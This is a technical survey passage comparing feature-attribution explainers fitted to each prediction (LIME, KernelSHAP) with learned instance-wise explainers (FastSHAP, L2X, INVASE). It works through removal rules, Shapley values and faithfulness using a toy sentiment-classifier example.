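# Faithfulness of feature-attribution explanations: additive explainers fitted to each prediction compared with learned instance-wise explainers

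## What a feature-attribution explanation is and what it should be faithful to

Feature attribution explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model by identifying the parts of the input that the prediction depended on. These parts might be the entries on a loan application, the words in a film review, or patches of an X-ray image. People want such explanations because many of the most accurate models, especially neural networks, are too complicated to understand by inspecting them directly.

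Two families of methods produce feature-attribution explanations. LIME and KernelSHAP, the best-known methods in the first family, run the model many times on altered copies of a single input and fit a small linear model to the results. Methods in the second family, which includes L2X, INVASE and FastSHAP, train a neural network once on many inputs, and that network then explains any new input in a single pass. Developers of both kinds of method present their explanations as faithful. Whether they are right depends on what an explanation is and what it should be faithful to, and researchers differ on both.

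### Black boxes, features and masks

In this field, a black box is a trained model that an explainer can query for outputs but cannot inspect internally. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), who introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?*, treated models as black boxes so that their explainer would work on any classifier, including ones not yet built.

A feature is a part of the input that an explanation can point to. It need not be something the model computes with. A text classifier may work on embeddings (long lists of numbers that stand for words), while the explanation points to the words themselves. An image classifier receives three colour values per pixel, while the explanation points to "super-pixels", patches of similar neighbouring pixels. Some model behaviour can't be explained in terms of these simpler features. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned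 photographs "retro". No list of present and absent patches can explain that label, because the tone is in every patch.

The basic operation is to remove some features and query the black box again. A mask is a list of zeros and ones that records which features stay. If S is the set of features that stay, the value function v(S) is the black box's output with only those features. For a classifier, the output is usually the probability of one class.

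For example, suppose a sentiment classifier receives a review of three words, "great", "not" and "plot", and let v(S) be the probability it gives to "positive" when only the words in S are present.

| Words kept | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|
| none | 0.5 |
| "great" | 0.9 |
| "not" | 0.4 |
| "great" and "not" | 0.2 |

Adding "plot" to any row doesn't change its score, so the full review scores 0.2 and the classifier labels it negative. The effect of "great" depends on whether "not" is present. On its own, "great" raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.9, but with "not" it lowers the probability from 0.4 to 0.2. Any explanation that gives "great" a single number has to combine these two opposite effects.

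### What takes the place of a removed feature

Most models can't accept missing features. A network with twelve inputs needs twelve numbers, so a removed feature has to be replaced with some value, and that value affects the result. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) sorts 26 explanation methods partly by how they do this. Four choices matter most here. In the formulas, f is the black box, x is the input and xₛ is the part of x that stays.

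- **Zero:** v(S) = f(xₛ, 0). This takes one query per mask, but zero may be a real value of the feature, and the model may treat it as one.
- **Mean or another default:** v(S) = f(xₛ, r), where r holds the stand-in values. LIME does this with images when it greys out a super-pixel.
- **Random draw:** v(S) = E[f(xₛ, X′)], where X′ holds values for the missing features taken from other examples in the data, without regard to the features that stay. The explainer averages over many draws. The usual name is marginal or interventional removal, and it is the default in KernelSHAP's software.
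- **Conditional draw:** v(S) = E[f(X) | Xₛ = xₛ]. The replacement values are ones that tend to occur together with the features that stay.

The conditional draw is the difficult one because the distribution is typically unknown and has to be approximated, as *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes. In *FastSHAP*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) address this with a surrogate, a second network trained on masked inputs to reproduce the black box's outputs. With perfect training, the surrogate's output equals the conditional average, and each mask then needs only one query.

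The four are related. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) defined SHAP scores with the conditional average. To compute them, they assumed that the features are independent, which makes the conditional draw the same as the random one, and optionally that the model is linear, which lets the mean replace the random draw. When both assumptions hold, these shortcuts do not change the scores. But words in a sentence and measurements of one body are not independent, and neural networks are not linear.

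Some operations called removal do not fully remove a feature's information. Covert and colleagues point out that blurring an image leaves large objects such as mountains recognisable. Less obviously, when LIME removes a categorical value from tabular data, it draws a replacement that differs from the original, so the replacement still depends on the removed value.

The values used to fill in for missing features can change the attribution even when the model and the prediction stay the same. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, illustrate this with the model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1). Measured against the reference point (0, 0), changing either feature alone leaves the output at 0, so each gets half the credit. Against the reference point (1, 0), the first feature already has its value, so the second gets all the credit. They conclude that every attribution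 method makes assumptions, and that authors should report these along with the scores.

The numbers in the three-word example also depend on the convention that a removed word leaves a blank. If the explainer had filled the gaps with words from other reviews, "great" might have appeared beside "terrible" in one query and "truly" in the next, and v("great") would have been an average over all these queries.

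### Scores or a subset, fitted or learned

Even with the removal rule fixed, v is usually too large to show in full. Three words have eight subsets. Film reviews in the IMDB collection, a standard test set, average 231 words, and a review of that length has more than 10⁶⁹ subsets. An explanation is therefore a summary of v, which can take two forms.

An attribution gives every feature a score. The two simplest methods give different scores for the toy review. Deleting each word in turn from the full review gives "great" a score of 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2 and "not" a score of 0.2 − 0.9 = −0.7. Adding each word in turn to the empty review gives "great" a score of 0.9 − 0.5 = +0.4 and "not" a score of 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1. "Plot" gets zero both ways. So "great" counts towards the negative prediction under the first method and against it under the second, even though both methods use the black box's outputs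 correctly. KernelSHAP estimates a compromise, the Shapley value from game theory, which averages a feature's effect over every order in which the features could be added.

A selection picks out a subset of important features, often with a fixed size K. If K is 1, the best choice for the toy review is "not", which alone gives 0.4, closer to the full review's 0.2 than any other single word gives. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) defines the ideal selection without fixing K, as the smallest subset that gives the same distribution over labels as the whole input. Here that subset is "great" and "not", which together give exactly 0.2. This selection is correct and complete, but it doesn't show whether each word raised or lowered the prediction.

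Explainers also differ in how they produce explanations. An additive explainer such as LIME or KernelSHAP fits a new linear model of feature presence to each prediction, then discards it. An instance-wise explainer is a network trained once over many inputs that returns an explanation specific to each. *Learning to Explain* (Chen, Song et al., 2018), which introduced L2X, describes this as globally learning a local explainer. Amortization means doing the heavy computation once, during training, so that each later explanation needs little.

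| | Fitted afresh to each input | Learned once for all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| **Scores (attribution)** | LIME, KernelSHAP | FastSHAP |
| **A subset (selection)** | Extremal Perturbations | L2X, INVASE |

Writers often treat the two distinctions as one, because the best-known methods are in the top-left and bottom-right cells. *An Additive Instance-Wise Approach to Multi-Class Model Interpretation* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) opens by contrasting attribution methods that fit a local additive model to each input with selection methods that train across all inputs, though its survey of earlier work does mention exceptions. FastSHAP and Extremal Perturbations belong in the other two cells. FastSHAP is a learned explainer that outputs a full set of additive scores, the same Shapley values that KernelSHAP estimates one input at a time. Extremal Perturbations runs a new search on each image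 for a region of a given size that keeps the prediction high.

How an explainer is fitted and what it outputs are separate distinctions, and confusing them can lead to wrong conclusions from a comparison. If L2X explains ten thousand reviews faster than LIME, that is because L2X learns its explainer once, so its speed is not evidence that selecting a subset of features is better than scoring them. Comparing KernelSHAP with FastSHAP under the same value function comes closer to isolating the effect of learning, because both aim to estimate the same Shapley values.

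The distinction between the rows is less sharp than the one between the columns. L2X's network produces a weight for every feature, and the explanation keeps the K largest. LIME first chooses K words and then fits weights to them. Keeping only the K top-ranked features turns scores into a subset, but the scores cannot be recovered from the subset alone.

### Faithful to the model or to the data

Faithfulness, also called fidelity, is how closely an explanation reflects what the black box's prediction depended on. Ribeiro and colleagues ask for it only locally, near the input being explained, arguing that a completely faithful explanation would often have to be a complete description of the model.

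An explanation can be faithful to a classifier even when it makes little sense to a reader. In one example from the LIME paper, a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" reached 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME's explanation of one prediction rested on "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words with no bearing on religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. A reader who judged the explanation by its plausibility would have rejected it, but those irrelevant words exposed the fault in the classifier.

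An explanation could instead aim to be faithful to the process that generated the data, regardless of what a particular model learned from it. The choice of removal rule strongly influences which standard an explanation meets, often without the user noticing. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, trained a linear model on 25,535 people from a US health survey to predict death within five years. The model used age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. They then computed Shapley values with body mass index included as a feature. Under the random draw, it received no credit. Under the conditional draw, it received some credit and the other features' shares shrank, because body mass index is correlated with features the model did use.

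The same could happen to "plot". When the gaps are filled with blanks, "plot" never changes the toy classifier's output. But suppose that reviewers who mention the plot tend to complain, so "not" appears more often in their reviews. A conditional draw that kept only "plot" would then put "not" in the gaps more often than usual. The average output would fall, and "plot" would get a negative score even though the classifier ignores it.

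Whether that is an error depends on the use. Chen and colleagues set up one case for each side. In the first, they trained a model on loan data to predict default, then had hypothetical applicants reset their features to the mean one at a time, in the order each explanation ranked them. Following the random-draw ranking reduced the predicted risk far more. This is unsurprising, because for a linear model, a feature's random-draw score is its coefficient times its distance from the mean, which is exactly how much the prediction changes when the feature is reset to the mean. The case still shows that an applicant needs an explanation of the bank's own model.

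For the second case, they used gene-expression measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response from 40 of 1,000 genes. They fitted a sparse linear model, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes than the random-draw ranking did. This is useful to a biologist choosing genes for further tests, who also wants to see the correlated genes that the model dropped. It worked about as well to train a different linear model that spreads its weight over correlated genes, and explain that model with the random draw. The second model took seconds to fit, while the conditional scores took six hours to compute.

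The random draw is therefore the better choice for fidelity as defined above, because it gives no credit to a feature the model does not use. However, it queries the model on combinations that never occur, such as a large waist with the body mass index of a slight person, and the model's behaviour on these may have little to do with its behaviour on real people. Covert and colleagues favour the conditional draw, arguing that only it is consistent with the ordinary rules of probability. The two rules give the same scores when features are independent.

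Six years later, researchers still disagree about whether to use the marginal or the conditional version. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) describes the marginal version as dominant in recent work, while *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, from the same month, calls the conditional version standard. Gnasso (2026), in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, treats them as estimates of two different quantities and declines to call either one uniformly preferable. *DynSHAP* (2026) distinguishes between what the model would predict after an intervention on a feature and what it would predict for a realistic example with that feature value. On that reading, a score can't be interpreted without knowing which rule was used to remove features.

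Learned explainers involve the same choice of target. They can be trained to select features that preserve the distribution of the real labels or that of a trained model's outputs, and only the second explains the model. L2X is trained on the black box's outputs. Covert and colleagues classify INVASE as scoring a subset by how well it predicts the label, so in its original form it is closer to an explanation of the data. FastSHAP accepts any value function, but its default surrogate approximates drawing the removed features from their distribution conditional on the kept ones. Its developers say that the resulting scores reflect the information a feature carries, not how the model uses the feature in its computation. If FastSHAP and KernelSHAP disagree about an input under their default settings, some of the gap may come from their different targets rather than from an error in either method.

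When an explanation is a selection of features, a common test of its fidelity to the model is post-hoc accuracy, the share of inputs for which the black box gives the same label when it receives only the selected features. Chen, Song and colleagues introduced this measure with L2X. They replaced every unselected word of a review with zeros and queried the black box again. On the toy review with K = 1, selecting "not" passes the test because the model's output of 0.4 is still negative, while selecting "great" raises the output to 0.9 and fails.

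## The case for fitting a separate additive model to each prediction

LIME and KernelSHAP explain each prediction with a linear model, but the black box need not be linear. LIME assumes that even a complicated classifier behaves simply near a single input, just as a short enough stretch of a curve is nearly straight. The idea has been very popular, and Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025), in *Which LIME should I trust?*, counted more than 21,000 papers that had cited LIME by January 2025.

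### How LIME builds an explanation

In the version that Ribeiro and colleagues published, LIME builds an explanation in five steps.

1. Draw several thousand masks. For each one, LIME picks at random how many features to keep, then which ones.
2. Turn each mask back into something the black box can read, such as a review with some words missing, and record the output for one class. A classifier with several classes needs a separate explanation for each.
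3. Weight each masked copy by its closeness to the original. The weight is exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between the two and σ, the kernel width, sets how quickly the weight falls off.
4. Choose K features with the Lasso, a form of regression that pushes weak coefficients to zero.
5. Fit a linear model to those K features by least squares and read off the coefficients.

In symbols, LIME looks for the linear model g that minimises

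Σ π(z) [f(z) − g(z′)]² + Ω(g)

Here z′ is a mask, z is the masked copy of the input, π(z) is its weight, and Ω(g) is a penalty for the complexity of the model g. With a limit of K features, the penalty is zero for models within the limit and infinite for larger ones. Finding the exact solution is intractable, so LIME approximates it with the Lasso.

Take the three-word review "great", "not", "plot" again. Suppose LIME draws each of the eight possible masks once and, to keep the arithmetic simple, weights them equally. The best linear fit is then

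0.65 + 0.1 × "great" − 0.4 × "not" + 0 × "plot"

where each word counts as 1 if present and 0 if absent. According to this explanation, "not" pushed the prediction down and "great" pushed it up a little. But the linear model gives the full review 0.35, while the black box gives it 0.2, and the full review is the very prediction that LIME set out to explain. Putting more weight on masks close to the full review narrows this gap, though it also changes the coefficients.

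Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether LIME finds the right features by applying it to models simple enough to read directly. They trained sparse logistic regressions and decision trees on book and DVD reviews, limiting each model to at most ten words for any review. LIME, also limited to ten words, recovered more than 90% of the words the models used. A simpler method that removed words one at a time did much worse on the decision trees, because removing one word often leaves a tree's output unchanged. This is a good reason to remove several features together, as LIME does. But the test measured only which words LIME named, so its coefficients could still have had the wrong size or sign.

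A second experiment tested whether the explanations help people. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students with some training in machine learning. Before seeing LIME's explanations, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. This was a favourable case for a linear explanation, because the classifier's decisions depended on a single cue.

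### Shapley values

LIME's weights are a matter of judgement, but Lundberg and Lee derived theirs from properties that an explanation should have. Those properties led them to the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1951 as a fair way to divide a joint payoff among players. In an explanation, the players are the features, and the payoff of a set S of features is v(S), the black box's output when only those features are kept.

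With d features, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S that leaves out feature i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The first bracket is the fraction of all feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. The second is the change in output from adding feature i to S.

The three words of the toy review have six orderings, but "plot" never changes the output, so only the order of the other two matters.

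| Order | Effect of adding "great" | Effect of adding "not" |
|---|---|---|
| "great" before "not" | 0.9 − 0.5 = +0.4 | 0.2 − 0.9 = −0.7 |
| "not" before "great" | 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2 | 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1 |
| Average (Shapley value) | +0.1 | −0.4 |

"Plot" scores 0. The three scores add up to −0.3, which is the difference between the full review's 0.2 and the empty review's 0.5.

Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, name four properties that only the Shapley values satisfy together:

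- Efficiency: the scores add up to the output on the full input minus the output with every feature removed.
- Null player: a feature that never changes the output, such as "plot", scores zero.
- Symmetry: two features that have the same effect on every set score the same.
- Additivity: if one model's output is the sum of two others', its scores are the sums of theirs.

Lundberg and Lee used a slightly different list of three requirements. "Local accuracy" requires the explanation to reproduce the output it explains. "Consistency" requires that a feature's score not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every context. The third requirement is that features missing from the input score zero. Lundberg and Lee proved that, once the removal rule is fixed, only one additive explanation meets all three, and its coefficients are the Shapley values.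 LIME's usual settings therefore break local accuracy, consistency or both. The linear fit broke local accuracy when it gave the toy review 0.35.

This proof shows that Shapley values are the right scores only if all of the properties are needed. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) points out that the Shapley value is unique only when the properties apply together, and that for any two of them, some other way of dividing the credit satisfies both.

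### KernelSHAP as a weighted regression

Computing Shapley values directly takes a query for every subset of features, which is out of the question for a 231-word review. KernelSHAP relies on the fact that the same values also solve a regression problem, a result that Musco and Witter trace back to 1988. The Shapley values are the scores φ that minimise

Σ μ(S) [v(∅) + Σ φᵢ − v(S)]²

The outer sum runs over every set S except the empty set and the full set, and the inner sum runs over the features in S. The scores must also add up to the total change in output, from every feature removed to every feature present. The weight μ(S), known as the Shapley kernel, is

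μ(S) = (d − 1) / [C(d, |S|) × |S| × (d − |S|)]

where C(d, |S|) is the number of sets of that size. For the empty and full sets the formula divides by zero. Lundberg and Lee read this as an infinite weight, which forces the linear model to match the black box exactly at both ends. The constraint on the sum of the scores has the same effect.

With ten features, KernelSHAP gives a set of one or nine features a weight of 0.1 and a set of five about 0.0014, one seventieth as much. The very small and very large sets count most, whereas LIME's kernel gives high weight only to masks close to the full input. Both methods fit a weighted linear model to masked queries, but KernelSHAP uses a different kernel and replaces LIME's penalty with a constraint.

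In practice, KernelSHAP samples masks with probability proportional to the kernel and solves the regression on that sample. The toy review is small enough to use every mask. With three features, the six sets that enter the sum each have weight one third, and the solution is 0.1, −0.4 and 0, the same as the averages in the table.

### What a linear model cannot represent

The scores are correct Shapley values, but the linear model they define is a poor copy of the classifier.

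| Words kept | Black box | Linear model with Shapley scores |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| "great" | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| "not" | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| "great" and "not" | 0.2 | 0.2 |

No other choice of scores would fix this, because adding "great" changes an additive model's output by the same amount whatever else is present. In the black box, adding "great" raises the output by 0.4 when "not" is absent and lowers it by 0.2 when "not" is present. An additive model that matched the first three rows would give 0.9 + 0.4 − 0.5 = 0.8 in the last row, but the black box gives 0.2. The difference of −0.6 is the interaction between the two words. The Shapley value splits it equally, which moves "great" from 0.4 to 0.1 and "not" from −0.1 to −0.4.

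Changing the scale of the output doesn't help either. Sarpong and Commey define a classifier's output as its raw score before conversion to a probability, and on that scale "great" would still raise the output in one context and lower it in the other.

The loss matters because very different classifiers can get the same explanation. A second black box whose outputs were those in the right-hand column would treat "great" as a mildly positive word in every context. Its Shapley values would also be 0.1, −0.4 and 0, so someone who saw only these values could not tell a classifier that handles negation from one that doesn't.

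An example from Lundberg and Lee's user study has the same structure. They described a sickness score that is 5 when a patient has only fever or only a cough, 2 when the patient has both, and 0 otherwise, and asked people to divide the credit for a score of 2. The answers agreed much better with SHAP, which gives each symptom 1, than with the other methods tested. But the task was to share out a total, which favours a method whose scores add up to that total. The study therefore supports Shapley values as a way to divide credit, but not as a description of the model. A reader who took the 1 for fever as its effect would be badly wrong about a patient with fever alone, who scores 5.

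One remedy is to report interactions as well. *KernelSHAP-IQ* (2024) extends the weighted regression from single features to pairs and larger groups. In the toy review, terms of 0.4 for "great" and −0.1 for "not", plus an interaction term of −0.6 for the pair, reproduce the black box exactly. But the explanation can get long, since a 231-word review has 26,565 pairs. *Using Shapley interactions to understand how models use structure* (2024) describes another option, the Shapley residual, which measures how far a model departs from the additive assumption. Computing it exactly takes too much computation for inputs as large as a language model's, so that paper uses an approximation based on pairs.

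A safeguard that needs less computation is to report how well the linear model fits. Ribeiro and colleagues accept that a faithful linear explanation may not exist when the model is highly non-linear even close to the input, and they suggest measuring the fit on the sampled masks and showing it to the user. LIME's definition also allows a small decision tree in place of the linear model. A tree that splits first on the presence of "not" and then on the presence of "great" would match the toy classifier exactly. The trouble with interactions therefore comes from the additive form, not from fitting each prediction separately.

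### Why fit each prediction separately

An additive explainer fitted to each prediction has no training phase and no second network whose mistakes a user could take for the black box's. It needs only the model's outputs and something to replace removed features, which can be a single baseline input, or a background sample if the explainer averages over random draws. It therefore works the same way on a random forest, a support vector machine or a neural network. A bank that buys a credit model without the data behind it could still explain a refusal on the day the model arrives. However, the explainer has to run a new round of queries for every input, which Jethani and colleagues designed FastSHAP to avoid.

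KernelSHAP also has a defined target, because the Shapley values are fixed once the user has chosen v. Any estimate of them therefore has a definite error. Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, proved that the estimate converges to the true values as the number of masks grows, provided that v is bounded. They could not prove that it is unbiased, meaning right on average at any given sample size, so they built a variant that provably is. They ran both 250 times on one prediction from a census income model and recommend the original because it had almost no bias and much less variance than the variant. They also showed how to calculate a margin of uncertainty for each score and how to detect when the estimate has converged. A user can keep drawing masks until the margins are small enough for the decision.

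KernelSHAP's scores converge in the long run, but they may still be inaccurate after a few thousand masks. Musco and Witter changed how the method samples masks and proved a finite-sample guarantee for their version, Leverage SHAP. The number of queries it needs grows only slightly faster than the number of features. With high probability, the regression error of its scores is then within a chosen percentage of the lowest possible. In their experiments, Leverage SHAP had about half the error of the optimised KernelSHAP in the standard software. Other researchers later proved finite-sample guarantees for KernelSHAP itself.

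That guarantee is relative to how well an additive model can fit v. If v is additive, the lowest possible error is zero, so the estimate must be exact. *Shapley Values* (2025) reaches the same conclusion for KernelSHAP, whose estimate is exact for an additive v once the sampled masks are varied enough to determine the scores. When features interact strongly, the guarantee allows a larger error for the same number of masks, so the scores are harder to estimate as well as less informative.

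Finally, a sampling error in one explanation does not carry over to others. If an unlucky draw of masks distorts the explanation of one loan refusal, the next applicant's explanation starts from new queries, and anyone who doubts a result can rerun that input with more masks. A flaw in a trained explainer can affect every similar applicant, and extra queries about one of them will not repair it. Fitting a separate model to each prediction contains only sampling errors, though, because a badly chosen baseline is used in every explanation and can distort all of them.

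### When the defined target is the wrong one

An estimate can be perfectly accurate and still mislead users if it measures something other than what they wanted to know. Critics published two sets of examples in 2026, neither of which relies on sampling error or correlated features.

*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) uses models small enough to check by hand. One has two features, each 0 or 1, and the four possible inputs are equally likely.

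| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

The input to explain is the first row. When feature 1 is 1, the output is 1 whatever the value of feature 2, so only a change to feature 1 can alter the prediction. Yet feature 1 has a Shapley value of 0, and feature 2 has 0.25. When neither feature is known, the average output is 0.75, and learning that feature 1 is 1 raises it to 1. When feature 2 is already known to be 1, the average is 1.25, and learning that feature 1 is 1 lowers it to 1. These two effects, +0.25 and −0.25, average to 0. Similarly, the effects of "great", +0.4 and −0.2, averaged to only 0.1.

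Létoffé and colleagues blame the value function, so they keep the Shapley formula and propose a new value function based on whether fixing the features in S guarantees the prediction. If v(S) were simply 1 when it does and 0 when it doesn't, feature 1 would get all the credit here. That answer is better for someone who wants to know what would change the outcome, but harder to obtain. A true guarantee covers every input that shares the fixed features, so establishing it requires a logical description of the model, which isn't available for a black box. Létoffé and colleagues also define a version that uses a sample of the model's behaviour, but its guarantee covers only that sample.

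*Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2026) shows the opposite error, in which features that a prediction doesn't use receive credit. In its simplest model, the output is X₁ + X₂ if X₆ is zero or negative, and X₃ + X₄ if X₆ is positive. All the features are independent and uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. When X₆ is negative, the output doesn't depend on X₃ or X₄, but the Shapley value of X₃ is still one quarter of X₃, while that of X₁ is three quarters of X₁. If X₁ is 0.2 and X₃ is 1, then X₃ scores 0.25 and X₁ only 0.15, so the unused feature ranks higher.

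The credit comes from masks that remove the switch, X₆. These masks replace X₆ with a random draw that is positive half the time, and the model uses X₃ whenever X₆ is positive. Amoukou and Brunel prove a general formula for models made of linear pieces on box-shaped regions, and they argue that the problem extends to neural networks with piecewise-linear units such as ReLU. They describe the affected features as irrelevant both locally and globally, but they count a feature as globally important only if it defines a border between regions. X₃ defines no border, yet it matters a great deal when X₆ is positive. Under their formula, a feature that the model uses in no region and at no border still scores zero, so the null-player property holds.

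Shapley values therefore describe v correctly here, and v includes what the model would do if the switch were unknown. This makes them suitable for explaining how the output moves from its average to its present value as the features become known, but not for identifying which features the model used for this input. Identifying those features is closer to the local fidelity that Ribeiro and colleagues had in mind.

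Amoukou and Brunel also measured how often this matters. They left the switch out and counted how many of the two features in use appeared among each method's top two. The share was 41% for Shapley values and 53% for LIME. With scores of three quarters and one quarter, the theory predicts about 80% for Shapley values, so something else in the experiment probably contributed to the low figure. The evidence against LIME is weaker in another way, since Amoukou and Brunel have no theorem for it. In one test, LIME gave non-zero scores to features with a coefficient of zero on both sides of the switch, but a fit to randomly drawn samples will rarely return exactly zero.

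Their alternative, R-LOCO, found 97%. It trains one model on all the features and others that each leave one out, and records how much each omission increases the error on each example. It then groups examples with similar patterns and assigns each example its group's average scores. On a harder model with interactions, it found 67%, compared with 44% for both Shapley values and LIME. But R-LOCO loses many of the advantages of additive explainers. It needs a dataset and a training phase, and a badly formed group distorts the explanations of all its members. Because its scores measure increases in error, a loan applicant also can't learn from them whether her income counted for or against her.

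## The case for training one explainer for all inputs

LIME and KernelSHAP fit a new additive model to each prediction. If a classifier treats "not" the same way in ten thousand reviews, they have to estimate its effect ten thousand times, with new queries to the classifier each time. An instance-wise explainer can learn the effect once from many reviews and apply it to new ones. L2X and INVASE use this approach to select features, and FastSHAP uses it to score them.

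### A selector and a predictor

L2X and INVASE each train two networks together, a selector and a predictor. The selector takes the whole input and produces a mask. The predictor receives only the features that the mask keeps and predicts the output from them. When the prediction is good, training makes the selector more likely to produce similar masks.

In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani and colleagues give one formula that covers both methods. The two networks maximise

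E[log q(y | m(x, s)) − λR(s)]

where s is the mask that the selector draws for the input x, m(x, s) is the masked input, and q is the probability that the predictor gives to the output y. R(s) is a penalty that grows with the number of features kept, and λ sets its weight. L2X drops the penalty and fixes the number of features at K.

A predictor, rather than the black box, scores the masks because the black box learned from complete inputs and its outputs on masked ones may be unreliable. The black box also supplies only outputs, whereas a selector learns most easily from a gradient, which shows how its score would change if the mask changed slightly. A predictor solves both problems because it is a neural network that trains on masked inputs. But a predictor that trains alongside the selector can learn to infer the prediction from which features were selected, a failure that Jethani and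 colleagues designed REAL-X to prevent.

Suppose the selector can keep one word of a three-word review, "great", "not", "plot", and the predictor has learned to match the classifier's outputs. The classifier gives the full review a 0.2 probability of being positive. If the predictor gives a probability p from the kept word alone, its expected log loss is −[0.2 ln p + 0.8 ln(1 − p)].

| Word kept | Probability of "positive" | Expected log loss |
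|---|---|---|
| "not" | 0.4 | 0.59 |
| "plot" | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| "great" | 0.9 | 1.86 |

The objective rewards a selector for preserving the full review's prediction, regardless of how far a word moves the output on its own. The selector should therefore keep "not", which also passes the post-hoc accuracy test. "Great" changes the output most when added to an empty review, but it fails the test and is a worse choice than even "plot", a word the classifier ignores.

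### How L2X learns to choose K features

L2X starts from mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The goal of Chen and colleagues was to find the K features that have the most mutual information with the black box's output. If X_S stands for the selected features and Y for a label drawn from the black box's probabilities, then

I(X_S; Y) = E[log P(Y | X_S) − log P(Y)]

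The second term doesn't depend on the selection, so maximising mutual information means choosing the features that best predict Y. Chen and colleagues proved that the best explainer picks, for each input, the K features that give the lowest expected value of −log P(Y | x_S). This is the loss in the table, with the true probabilities in place of the predictor's.

Those true probabilities are out of reach. P(Y | X_S) is the black box's average output over all inputs that share the selected features, and there are about 10¹⁷ ways to select ten words from a 231-word review. L2X replaces P with a predictor Q, relying on the inequality

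E[log P(Y | X_S)] ≥ E[log Q(Y | X_S)]

The two sides are equal only when Q matches P. The right-hand side is a variational lower bound, which both networks can be trained to raise. A better predictor brings the bound closer to the true value, and a better selector raises the true value itself. A single predictor handles every selection by taking the input with the unselected features set to zero.

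The remaining obstacle is that a selection is all or nothing. A small change in the selector's weights usually leaves the selected words as they were and occasionally swaps one for another, so there is no gradient to follow. L2X gets round this with the Gumbel-Softmax relaxation, which *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* (2016) describes. It builds on an older trick for drawing one feature at random with probabilities p₁ to p_d. The trick adds a random number Gᵢ = −log(−log uᵢ) to each log pᵢ, where uᵢ is uniform between 0 and 1, and takes the feature with the largest total. The relaxation replaces "take the largest" with a smooth formula:

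Cᵢ = exp((log pᵢ + Gᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((log pⱼ + Gⱼ)/τ)

Each feature now gets a share between 0 and 1, and the shares add up to 1. The temperature τ controls how close the shares come to selecting a single feature. Suppose the selector gives "great", "not" and "plot" probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, and the random numbers are 0.5, 0.2 and 1.0. At a temperature of 1, the shares are 0.33, 0.49 and 0.18. At 0.1, the value L2X uses, they are 0.02, 0.98 and almost 0, so "not" is nearly the only word selected. The shares still change smoothly with the probabilities, which gives the selector a gradient.

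To select K features, L2X draws K sets of shares and gives each feature the largest share it received in any of them. Two draws can favour the same feature, so the resulting soft mask may keep fewer than K. L2X then multiplies the input by this mask, and the two networks maximise

E[Σ P(y | X) log g(V ⊙ X, y)]

where the sum runs over the classes, V ⊙ X is the input multiplied by the soft mask V, and g is the predictor's probability for class y. P(y | X) is the black box's output on the complete input. Training therefore needs no labels, and L2X never queries the black box on a masked input. LIME and KernelSHAP depend on such queries.

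L2X explains a new input by running the selector once and keeping the K features with the largest weights, without adding random numbers. *Explainability as statistical inference* (2022) shows that L2X's objective is also a lower bound on the likelihood of the black box's labels under a model that selects features and then predicts from them. In that model, a separate component sets the unselected features to zero, and a user could replace it with one that fills in more realistic values.

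Chen and colleagues tested L2X on four artificial datasets with ten features each, where they knew which features mattered. In one, the label depended on the product of two features, so neither was informative alone. L2X was among the best methods on that dataset, along with KernelSHAP and DeepLIFT, a method specific to neural networks. L2X beat every other method on a dataset where the features' effects on the log-odds add up, which suggests that its advantage didn't come only from dropping the additive form.

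L2X also did best on a dataset in which the first feature is a switch that determines which four others matter. But the score was the median rank of the five true features. A method could rank the other four first and the switch last and still get a perfect median, so the result doesn't show that L2X found the switch.

### How INVASE decides how many features to keep

With K set to 1, L2X can't select both "great" and "not", although only the pair reproduces the full review's 0.2. With K set to 2, it has to add a second word to a review whose label depends on one. Yoon, Jordon and van der Schaar (2019), in *INVASE*, removed this limit by letting the number of features differ from input to input. INVASE's goal is to minimise

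E[KL(P(Y | x) ‖ P(Y | x_S)) + λ|S|]

where |S| is the number of features kept. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it is zero when the kept features give the same probabilities as the whole input.

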